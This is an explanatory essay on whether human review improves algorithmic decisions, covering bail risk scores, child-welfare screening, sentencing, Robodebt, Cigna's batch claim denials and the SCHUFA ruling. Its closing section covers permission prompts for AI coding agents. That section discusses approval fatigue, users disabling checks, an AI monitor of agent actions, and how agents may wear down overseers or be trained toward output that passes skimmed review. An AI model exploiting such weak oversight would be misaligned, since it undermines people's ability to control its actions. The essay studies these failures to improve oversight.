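*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where each defendant gets two scores from 1 to 6. One predicts whether they will miss a court date, and the other whether police will arrest them for a new crime before the case ends. A simple points system calculates both scores from facts such as age, past convictions and current charges. The algorithm recommends detaining defendants with the highest new-crime score, about one in six, and releasing everyone else.

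Judges may overrule the recommendation, but by law they can consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, which here means missing court or being arrested again. They cannot, for example, detain someone for refusing to admit guilt. The judge and the algorithm therefore have the same task, which makes bail unusually suitable for comparing them.

Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

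### How most judges did worse than the score

A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if they are good at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

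A study of 37,855 cases from 62 judges between 2016 and 2020 found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, or about 300 extra offences a year. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random.

These are estimates because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. Suppose 100 defendants have the same low score. A judge releases 80 of them, and eight of those commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released all 100, but the result depends on the 20 whom the judge detained:

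| Whom the judge detained | Misconduct among the 20, if released | Total if all 100 go free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly risky defendants | 10 | 18 |
| A random selection | 2 | 10 |
| Only safe defendants | 0 | 8 |

The court's records would look the same in all three scenarios. An analyst who assumed that the detained defendants resembled the released ones would expect ten cases of misconduct. If the judge had spotted the risky defendants, that assumption would make the algorithm look much better than it was. When Angelova and colleagues assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

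Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigns defendants to judges more or less by chance. Some judges release nearly everyone, so few of their defendants' outcomes are missing. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if all were released. Among the 83% who were released, the rate was 15.9%.

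Together, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% for the detained defendants, which would mean that the judges jailed safer people than they released. But this result is sensitive to small errors in the 14.7% figure, which has a standard error of one point. If the true figure were two points higher, the rate among the detained would be about 21%, and the judges as a group would have done better than chance. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust, because at least 87% of them still did worse when Angelova and colleagues relied less on extending the line.

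### What the better judges did differently

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm show that human review can improve on it even when both have the same task. Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify which individual judges did better, so they compared those who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with the rest. The better group overruled the algorithm about as often as the worse group and had no more experience. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

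The two groups also treated the facts behind the score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They also set money bail about ten percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for addiction. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money problems, and less to race.

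The weaker judges also reacted more to bad news. After police arrested an unrelated defendant who was on release for a serious violent crime, these judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates barely changed. Across all judges, the drop in releases did not detectably reduce the rate of misconduct.

Elections have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before they faced re-election, again with little change in misconduct. Judges may follow a score for political protection, so frequent agreement does not show that they find it convincing.

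A court that let only its better judges overrule the algorithm would need far more cases per judge to identify them. Teaching all judges which facts to ignore is more practical, although none of these studies tested whether it works.

### A contrary result from Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge was randomly shown or not shown a risk score and its recommendation. Seeing them did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following every recommendation would have produced more errors than the judge made.

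Random assignment solves part of the problem of missing outcomes, because both groups of cases should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. If fewer offences occur in one group, the judge must have set bail for more of those people. But no case in the trial was decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range of possible results for how the score alone would compare with judges.

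The Dane County trial conflicts less with the findings of Angelova and colleagues than it appears to. The algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, whereas the judge imposed it in 25% of the cases decided without the score. Most defendants would not have offended, so a stricter rule makes more mistakes if needless bail counts the same as a missed offender. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing judges with the algorithm at equal release rates. An algorithm can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them. The trial also covered only one judge, who may have been better than most.

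### Sentencing in Virginia

A bail judge is supposed to consider only risk, but a judge passing sentence must also consider what the offender deserves. In 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score for people who were convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud and faced jail or prison under its sentencing guidelines. The state would recommend a lighter alternative, such as probation, for the quarter with the lowest scores. Judges had to give written reasons for departing from the guidelines. But the usual jail or prison term still counted as following them, so a judge could ignore the recommendation without explanation.

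*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. According to the paper's 2019 draft, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one. Low scorers got shorter sentences and high scorers got longer ones, which left the total length of sentences about the same.

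Age is much of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. According to the draft's estimates, strict obedience to the algorithm would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual rise was four points. The judges' leniency served a legitimate aim that the score leaves out, though it would count as an error if the only goal were preventing crime.

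Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. In the courts that responded most to the scores, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Missing outcomes are less of a problem in Stevenson and Doleac's study, which tested whether reoffending fell overall after risk scores were introduced, compared with defendants who weren't eligible for a score. This method accounts for the crimes that prison prevented. Comparing jailed defendants directly with those on probation would make the jailed group look safer, because prisoners have little opportunity to commit crimes outside.

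Risk scores often seem to have little effect on judges' decisions. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that such tools had so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. In interviews described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges called a sentencing tool "useless" and "a waste of time", and some interviewees did not know that their courts were supposed to use it. Explicit recommendations can still change decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge can point to the recommendation if the defendant later offends.

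### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that uses county records to predict whether the authorities will remove the child from home or receive another report. When the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the system labels the investigation "mandatory", although the screener can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

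A technical fault then caused the system to treat some facts about families as zero. Most scores stayed close to correct, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen, using 11,802 reports in which workers had a choice.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory", but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They did better when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

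The workers were therefore not following the scores blindly, but they still accepted more than half of the false "mandatory" labels. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the algorithm would have produced with the right data, so a worker who departed from a wrong score was not necessarily right about the child.

The workers may not have noticed the errors either. They could listen to the caller and read the family's records, and may have reached the right decision without suspecting the score. The participants in the heart-sound trial had much less information to use once the AI began to fail. A reviewer with independent information can therefore correct individual errors without recognising that the system is broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the facts behind each score.

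Investigators' later decisions seem to support the workers, but those decisions cover only families that workers chose to investigate. Among the visited families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. These figures would look just as good if workers had picked out the most alarming cases and missed many others.

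### Racial gaps in investigations

Cheng and colleagues (2022) asked whether Allegheny's workers reduced the racial disparities that the algorithm alone would have produced. After the county supplied corrected data, the same team repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
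| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (estimate) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers thus kept the tool from widening the gap, but the gap stayed about as large as before. Following the tool alone would also have led to more investigations of children of both races, so this comparison, unlike the one for bail judges, is not at equal rates. The higher rate probably does not explain the whole difference, because Black children would have been investigated 1.36 times as often as white children under the tool alone, compared with 1.16 times under the workers' decisions.

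Accuracy matters too, because workers could narrow the gap by overlooking children in danger. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time, and workers using it were right 46.5% of the time. With the corrected data, the tool was right 48.4% of the time and the workers 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer say which is more accurate.

Missing outcomes may also make the workers look more accurate than they are. If a worker wrongly declines to investigate a child whom the tool rated as high risk, the authorities are unlikely to remove that child from home unless someone makes another report. If removal is the test of danger, the worker's mistake then counts as a correct decision, and the tool's correct warning counts as a false alarm.

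### A trial that followed children into hospital

Grimon and Mills (2025) reduced this problem in *Better Together?* by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Their trial included 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five workers discussed each report, with access to the family's risk score assigned at random.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score. It summarized the family's history, which seems to have left them more time to discuss what had changed at home.

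The trial did not test the algorithm deciding alone, for legal and practical reasons. Grimon and Mills estimated that workers with the score would probably have done better than the score alone, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison between workers with and without it. Even that comparison is not overwhelming evidence, because the combined measure of harm fell by only 0.05 standard deviations when workers had the score, which was just statistically significant, and a child can be injured without anyone being at fault.

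### Why caseworkers did better than judges

Information probably explains part of the difference between the caseworkers and the judges. Colorado's algorithm did not use the current allegation, so a child could have a low score despite a clear report of sexual abuse. The caseworkers heard the allegation before they saw the score. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. It included some facts that the algorithm did not use, but most judges used them badly.

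Allegheny's algorithm also left more errors to correct, because it was partly broken while the bail algorithm was working normally. Someone who caught the same share of errors and wrongly overrode the same share of correct scores in both places could reduce errors in Allegheny and increase them in the bail court. Allegheny's workers might also have done worse than a fully working algorithm, but De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test that.

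Judges and call screeners both got poor feedback on their decisions. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a serious crime, but never about a detained one who would have caused no trouble. A call screener has the same difficulty with families that nobody visits. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about defendants who went on to commit misconduct. This could help, but it might also make judges more fearful unless they hear as much about those who behaved well.

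The Allegheny workers had learned to assess families before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start the job with the score will be as good at assessing families without it. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who never practise.

Workload is a less convincing explanation than it first appears, because bail hearings generally last less than five minutes and the Colorado teams also had only minutes for each family. Each team, however, had several people who had to agree on a decision. Grimon and Mills found that the score reduced disparities more in larger teams. A colleague's second opinion may help more than extra time alone, though no one has tested this against the other explanations.

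### What a court owes a defendant besides accuracy

A court with a perfect ranking of defendants by risk would still have to decide how many to jail. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year. At the implied misconduct rate of 9%, roughly 170 of them would miss court or be arrested again. Even if the rate were 21%, almost four in five of the people in jail would have done neither. Whether preventing that misconduct justifies jailing the others is a moral question that someone has to answer before an algorithm can recommend detention.

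Defendants also need to be able to contest a decision, but Stevenson and Doleac note that some companies keep their scoring methods secret. Decisions based on a points system that anyone can check are easier to contest, but a defendant may still need a person to listen when the points leave out something important, such as a new job or a place in a treatment programme.

Requiring a judge does not guarantee such a hearing. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, defendants appeared by video from jail, usually after the judge had already decided. The judge typically asked them no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. If the mandate is meant to let defendants be heard, the court would have to hear them before deciding.

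## Human sign-off that exists only on paper

Requiring a human reviewer can increase total risk even if the reviewer never makes a decision worse. If officials adopt a faulty system because a person will check its output, and that person then approves nearly everything, people are harmed by errors from a system that officials might otherwise have rejected. This false assurance is a countervailing risk of the oversight mandate, and it is easy to miss because every case is recorded as reviewed.

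### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official papers. They took three approaches:

- Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion and may depart from the algorithm.
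- Seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, though none defined it precisely.

Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that most people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He cites research on automation bias and on judges whose overrides made outcomes worse. He also mentions Allegheny County's call screeners, who corrected many wrong scores, but treats them as an exception. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled contain more exceptions, since people often improved on an AI when they were better than it at the task. Green advises assuming that oversight fails until someone shows that it works, which is therefore easier to defend than claiming that it always fails.

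The second flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries about errors and due process still apply.

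The reviewer also gives managers someone to blame. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false face recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief himself said the software was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is accurate enough for the stakes and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual circumstances. It would also have to test whether its staff can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology.

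This would probably prevent some bad purchases, but it puts the burden of proof entirely on the new system. Where the evidence is weak, Green would by default have people keep deciding alone, and they may be making more mistakes than the algorithm would. An agency should also have to report the error rate of its existing process.

### How false assurance adds errors

The basic test of whether review is worthwhile compares a reviewed system with the same system unreviewed. But if the agency adopted the system only because of the reviewer, the right comparison is with whatever the agency would have used instead.

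Suppose an agency's staff get 7% of cases wrong. An algorithm gets 10% wrong, but officials expect reviewers to catch 60% of its errors, so they adopt it. The reviewers actually catch 5%. Leaving wrongful overrides aside, the results for 10,000 cases are:

| Arrangement | Errors |
| --- | --- |
| Staff decide without the algorithm | 700 |
| Algorithm with the review that officials expected | 400 |
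| Algorithm with the review that takes place | 950 |
| Algorithm alone | 1,000 |

The reviewers prevent 50 errors, but requiring them has added 250 if the agency would otherwise have kept its old process. They would need to catch 30% of the algorithm's errors to match the staff. If the agency would have adopted the algorithm anyway, even this weak review reduces errors.

So much depends on whether the promise of review led officials to adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected, and nobody has measured how often that happens. The documents Green collected show officials citing human reviewers to defend their systems. Allegheny County, for example, said its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. This suggests that officials find human review reassuring, but it doesn't show that the county would have dropped the tool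 without it.

Officials may find it especially hard to check their assumptions about language models. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that a police report or summary often has no agreed correct version, so a force cannot calculate an error rate. In that case it cannot calculate a catch rate either. They want police to pause operational use until better evidence exists. That may be too sweeping, because a force could still test narrower questions, such as whether officers notice when a summary leaves out a witness's alibi.

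### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a simple scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and chose answers from fixed lists. The computer combined these answers with information already on file, gave each answer up to eight points and recommended a profile. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the system classed roughly one third of people as lacking "employment potential", and they were formally excluded from most employment programmes.

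Clerks had the final say but had to give a reason only when they disagreed with the computer. They changed fewer than 4% of the results. The designers had meant the computer to advise, but HIIG found that many clerks treated it as the decision-maker, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment.

A low rate of changes does not prove that review is nominal. If a system is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer will change only 3% of its results. But the Polish labour ministry had no good reason to expect such accuracy. It had not tested whether the profiles matched people's needs or their chances of finding work. It had adjusted the formula so that about 60% of people would land in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and it later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. Clerks who doubted a profile III assignment had no correct answer to check it against.

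They also could not correct for flawed scoring rules in individual cases. One question counted willingness to work without a contract in a person's favour, although Polish law requires a written contract. The ministry kept the formula secret.

The official count of changes misses some of the clerks' influence, because some clerks adjusted the answers they entered to get the profile the unemployed person wanted, which left no override in the records. This may have helped people whom the formula treated badly, but only if they happened to meet a sympathetic clerk.

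The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog, won a court case that made the scoring rules public. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the system could use, rather than leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The government withdrew the system in 2019. Outside institutions had provided a check that the clerks could not, which supports Green's case for institutional oversight. However, the tribunal objected to the procedure and did not rule on the quality of the profiles.

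### Cigna's batch denials

The American health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to compare the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject it in a batch with many others. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

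At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. At five minutes per claim, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors for the two months. Many states required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds, so Cigna had a strong financial reason to meet the requirement as cheaply as possible.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was not AI but a simple way to match codes and pay doctors faster for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

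The last point matters because a patient who has already had a blood test does not lose it. But the patient may have to pay for it and may hesitate to have another. Cigna's description of the software also makes the doctor's role harder to justify. The doctor adds nothing if matching codes is enough to decide a claim. If the decision depends on the patient's condition, the doctor has to read the file, and nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds.

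Several states have since passed stricter laws. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care as not medically necessary, and that person must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement.

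The laws sensibly focus on denials, so insurers can still approve claims automatically and patients don't have to wait for a doctor to agree. Arizona's wording appears to rule out signing in batches. However, Cigna's doctors were already supposed to exercise medical judgement under the old rules. To enforce the new laws, inspectors will need records of which files the doctor opened and for how long.

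Even a conscientious reviewer can drift into reviewing in name only. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. Spatola adds that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for staff to accept the output. Legally requiring a doctor's signature does not change those targets.

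### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

Reviewers can also fail when they ignore the system's advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe the experiment, which had three stages:

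1. They recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.
2. They trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.
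3. They asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. The professionals saw the generic AI's advice, the fair AI's advice or none, at random, and earned more if they chose well.

The professionals knew which kind of AI they had. Those with the generic version had read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They were still just as likely to follow it as the others were to follow the fair version, and they rated it as equally fair.

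| | Choices by gender | Choices by nationality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Little change |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans more strongly |

Oversight therefore did not correct the discrimination. The generic AI's effect on gender is less certain than the table suggests. The longer account, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), finds that the AI turned male professionals' preference for women into a preference for men, and that the effect was weaker among female professionals.

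The professionals followed even the AI's strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. Because they ignored so much of the AI's advice, they probably passed on less of its discrimination than if it had decided alone. But they ignored useful advice too. Bankers with the generic AI chose applicants who repaid 109.8 points on average, about the same as without AI, while the applicants it recommended repaid 119.8.

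That gap is probably an overestimate. Gaudeul and colleagues trained the models on the same applicants that the professionals later judged, and did not test the models on new people. The professionals also had no CV or conversation, so they lacked the independent information that helps a reviewer catch a machine's mistakes. In real hiring they might do better, or they might have more room to favour people like themselves.

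The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when making such decisions, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the final decisions for bias as well as testing the AI. An employer that tested only the fair AI would have found that it ignored nationality, but would have missed that German professionals using it still favoured Germans.

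### The SCHUFA ruling

If a reviewer nearly always accepts a score, the law can treat the score itself as the decision, as the EU's Court of Justice did in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. The case began when a rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA, a credit-scoring agency, how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

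If the Court of Justice had agreed, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every instance. The Court of Justice instead applied Article 22 to the agency wherever lenders draw strongly on its score. The agency then needs a legal basis for making such decisions and must provide the accompanying safeguards.

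The ruling makes it harder for organisations to escape Article 22 by placing a person at the end of the process. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that European data protection guidelines had already warned against "fabricating human involvement". The EDPS suggests going further and presuming that a process is automated wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. By this reasoning, it would be hard to call the Polish clerks the real decision-makers.

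Measuring reliance by how often reviewers agree with the machine could encourage bad overrides. Suppose a system makes 500 errors in 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and its reviewers reverse 500 decisions at random to look independent. On average they correct 25 errors and reverse 475 correct decisions, which raises the total number of errors to 950. They agree with the system 95% of the time, as a perfect reviewer would, so a regulator can tell the two apart only by checking which decisions they changed.

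### Debts without a human check in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes human checks. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, and the tax office held a record of their annual income. Government officers used to investigate when the two didn't match, often by asking employers for payroll records, and handled roughly 20,000 cases a year. From 2016 an automated system, which was ordinary software following a fixed rule rather than AI, sent out about 20,000 letters a week. If people did not supply evidence of their earnings, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

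The rule fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone claims benefits during six months without a job, then earns A$26,000 in the next six. Averaging gives them an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the system flags undeclared earnings for the months they were unemployed and sends them a demand to repay benefits they were entitled to.

In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

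A nominal reviewer would almost certainly not have stopped the scheme. Someone told to check whether the computer had applied the rule correctly would have found that it had. At the speed ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, one person could have approved a debt for each of the 433,000 people in 144 hours, less than four weeks of full-time work. Officers had sometimes used averaging even before the scheme, so having a person involved did not reliably prevent it.

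It was also not enough for staff to recognise the problem. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the head of the department that it was treating people unjustly, but the scheme continued. A reviewer with the power to refuse a debt until payroll records arrived could have prevented the error, because those records contained the information that averaging discarded.

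### When weak review still helps

Even a poor check can limit the damage if it takes time. At the old rate of 20,000 cases a year, reaching 433,000 people would have taken more than 21 years, even if officers had used averaging in every case. Courts and journalists would have had a chance to expose the rule before it affected most of those people. The delay would also have slowed the recovery of genuine debts, but that is usually less harmful than taking money from people who do not owe it. In medicine, delay can do more harm than it prevents, because patients may suffer while they wait.

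Flawed review may have improved decisions at Michigan's unemployment agency, where fraud findings were wrong far less often if a person had checked them.

Nominal review can also leave useful records. ProPublica could calculate the 1.2 seconds because Cigna had logged its doctors' denials. A log with only the reviewer's name and the word "approved" would have been much less revealing, and could even have helped the company by suggesting that a doctor had read the file.

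Appeals are a stronger protection, but only for people who use them. According to ProPublica, Cigna had estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a denial of this kind. At that rate, if an insurer wrongly denied 1,000 claims and corrected every one that a patient appealed, 950 errors would remain. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that the original decisions were right.

In Australia, some people did appeal and win. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare cases, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings, but it kept raising debts the same way until a Federal Court case in November 2019. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn about them. The appeals would have protected far more people if the department had been required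 either to contest each ruling in a higher court or to apply it to every similar debt.

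## Approving the actions of software agents one by one

A software agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by operating other programs, for example by editing files, sending emails or buying tickets. In coding tools, having a person approve each action appears to catch few dangerous actions, and many users switch the approval step off. People who supervise agents often have to approve technical steps they can't easily read, and may face dozens of them in an afternoon.

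### How a permission prompt works

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in a website. The agent reads the code, edits a file, runs a test and uses the result to choose its next step. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user for approval before every file edit and command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This kept the user in the loop, so the agent had to wait at each of these steps if the user was away.

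The approval prompt often shows a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short, routine-looking command that runs a setup script, where approving the command allows whatever the script contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions had gone through automatically, for instance because the user had turned the prompts off. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. Some reports involved both problems.

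### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

As with the Polish clerks who rarely changed a profile, neither number proves that reviewers were careless, because most of the proposed actions may have been safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against the opposite mistake of treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since people may approve actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

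Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work. This suggests that people read proposals they can understand. It doesn't measure how much danger they caught, because people may reject a plan when they prefer another approach.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides more direct evidence. Partway through each coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because about 83% of testers failed to refuse the command even early in a session. Rest breaks alone would therefore not fix it.

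Anthropic's automatic check, an AI model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the commands it missed. Requiring a person to approve everything the check had passed would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells the tool and benefits when it runs longer without interruption. The testers also worked in a test environment, and a developer whose own database was at stake might have checked more carefully. But the testers caught only 13.6%, so real users could catch several times as much and still catch less than the automatic check.

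People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automatic check, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

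The group with standing rules let through 148 of 245 unwanted actions, or 60%. The difference Yan reports implies that people asked to approve each action let through about 40%, slightly fewer than the automatic check did.

Two differences between the studies probably explain much of the gap. Seven unwanted actions out of 18 are easier to notice than one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is what Anthropic's testers saw. Most people also understand "spend money" better than a line of code.

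### Users who switch the prompts off

Frequent prompts also lead some users to switch to a less protected mode. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully.

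If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, a quarter of them never reach a reviewer. Even if reviewers caught all the rest, the prompts would stop only 75%, less than the automatic check stopped in the tester experiment. This estimate may exaggerate the harm, since some people who switch off the prompts work on isolated machines where an agent can do little damage. A law could forbid switching them off, but users could still click "yes" without reading, which would replace displacement with nominal review.

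### How agents may wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with use, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user takes shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passed its tests. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work, which was Bainbridge's worry.

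They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train the next version on them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour such output, which makes careful review even less likely.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Type of remedy | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind |
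| Choice of decisions | The agent works within set limits and presents related changes together for review |
| Monitoring | Managers track review times and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI and learn to notice when their attention is fading |
| Scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts |
| Roles | Reviewers have the right expertise, do not benefit from approval and have no output targets that discourage scrutiny |

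The paper reviews existing research and does not test these remedies on agents. The claim that supervision itself damages skill goes further than the evidence, because the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no lasting loss. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and have not measured it. The evidence for approval fatigue is stronger, since Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session.

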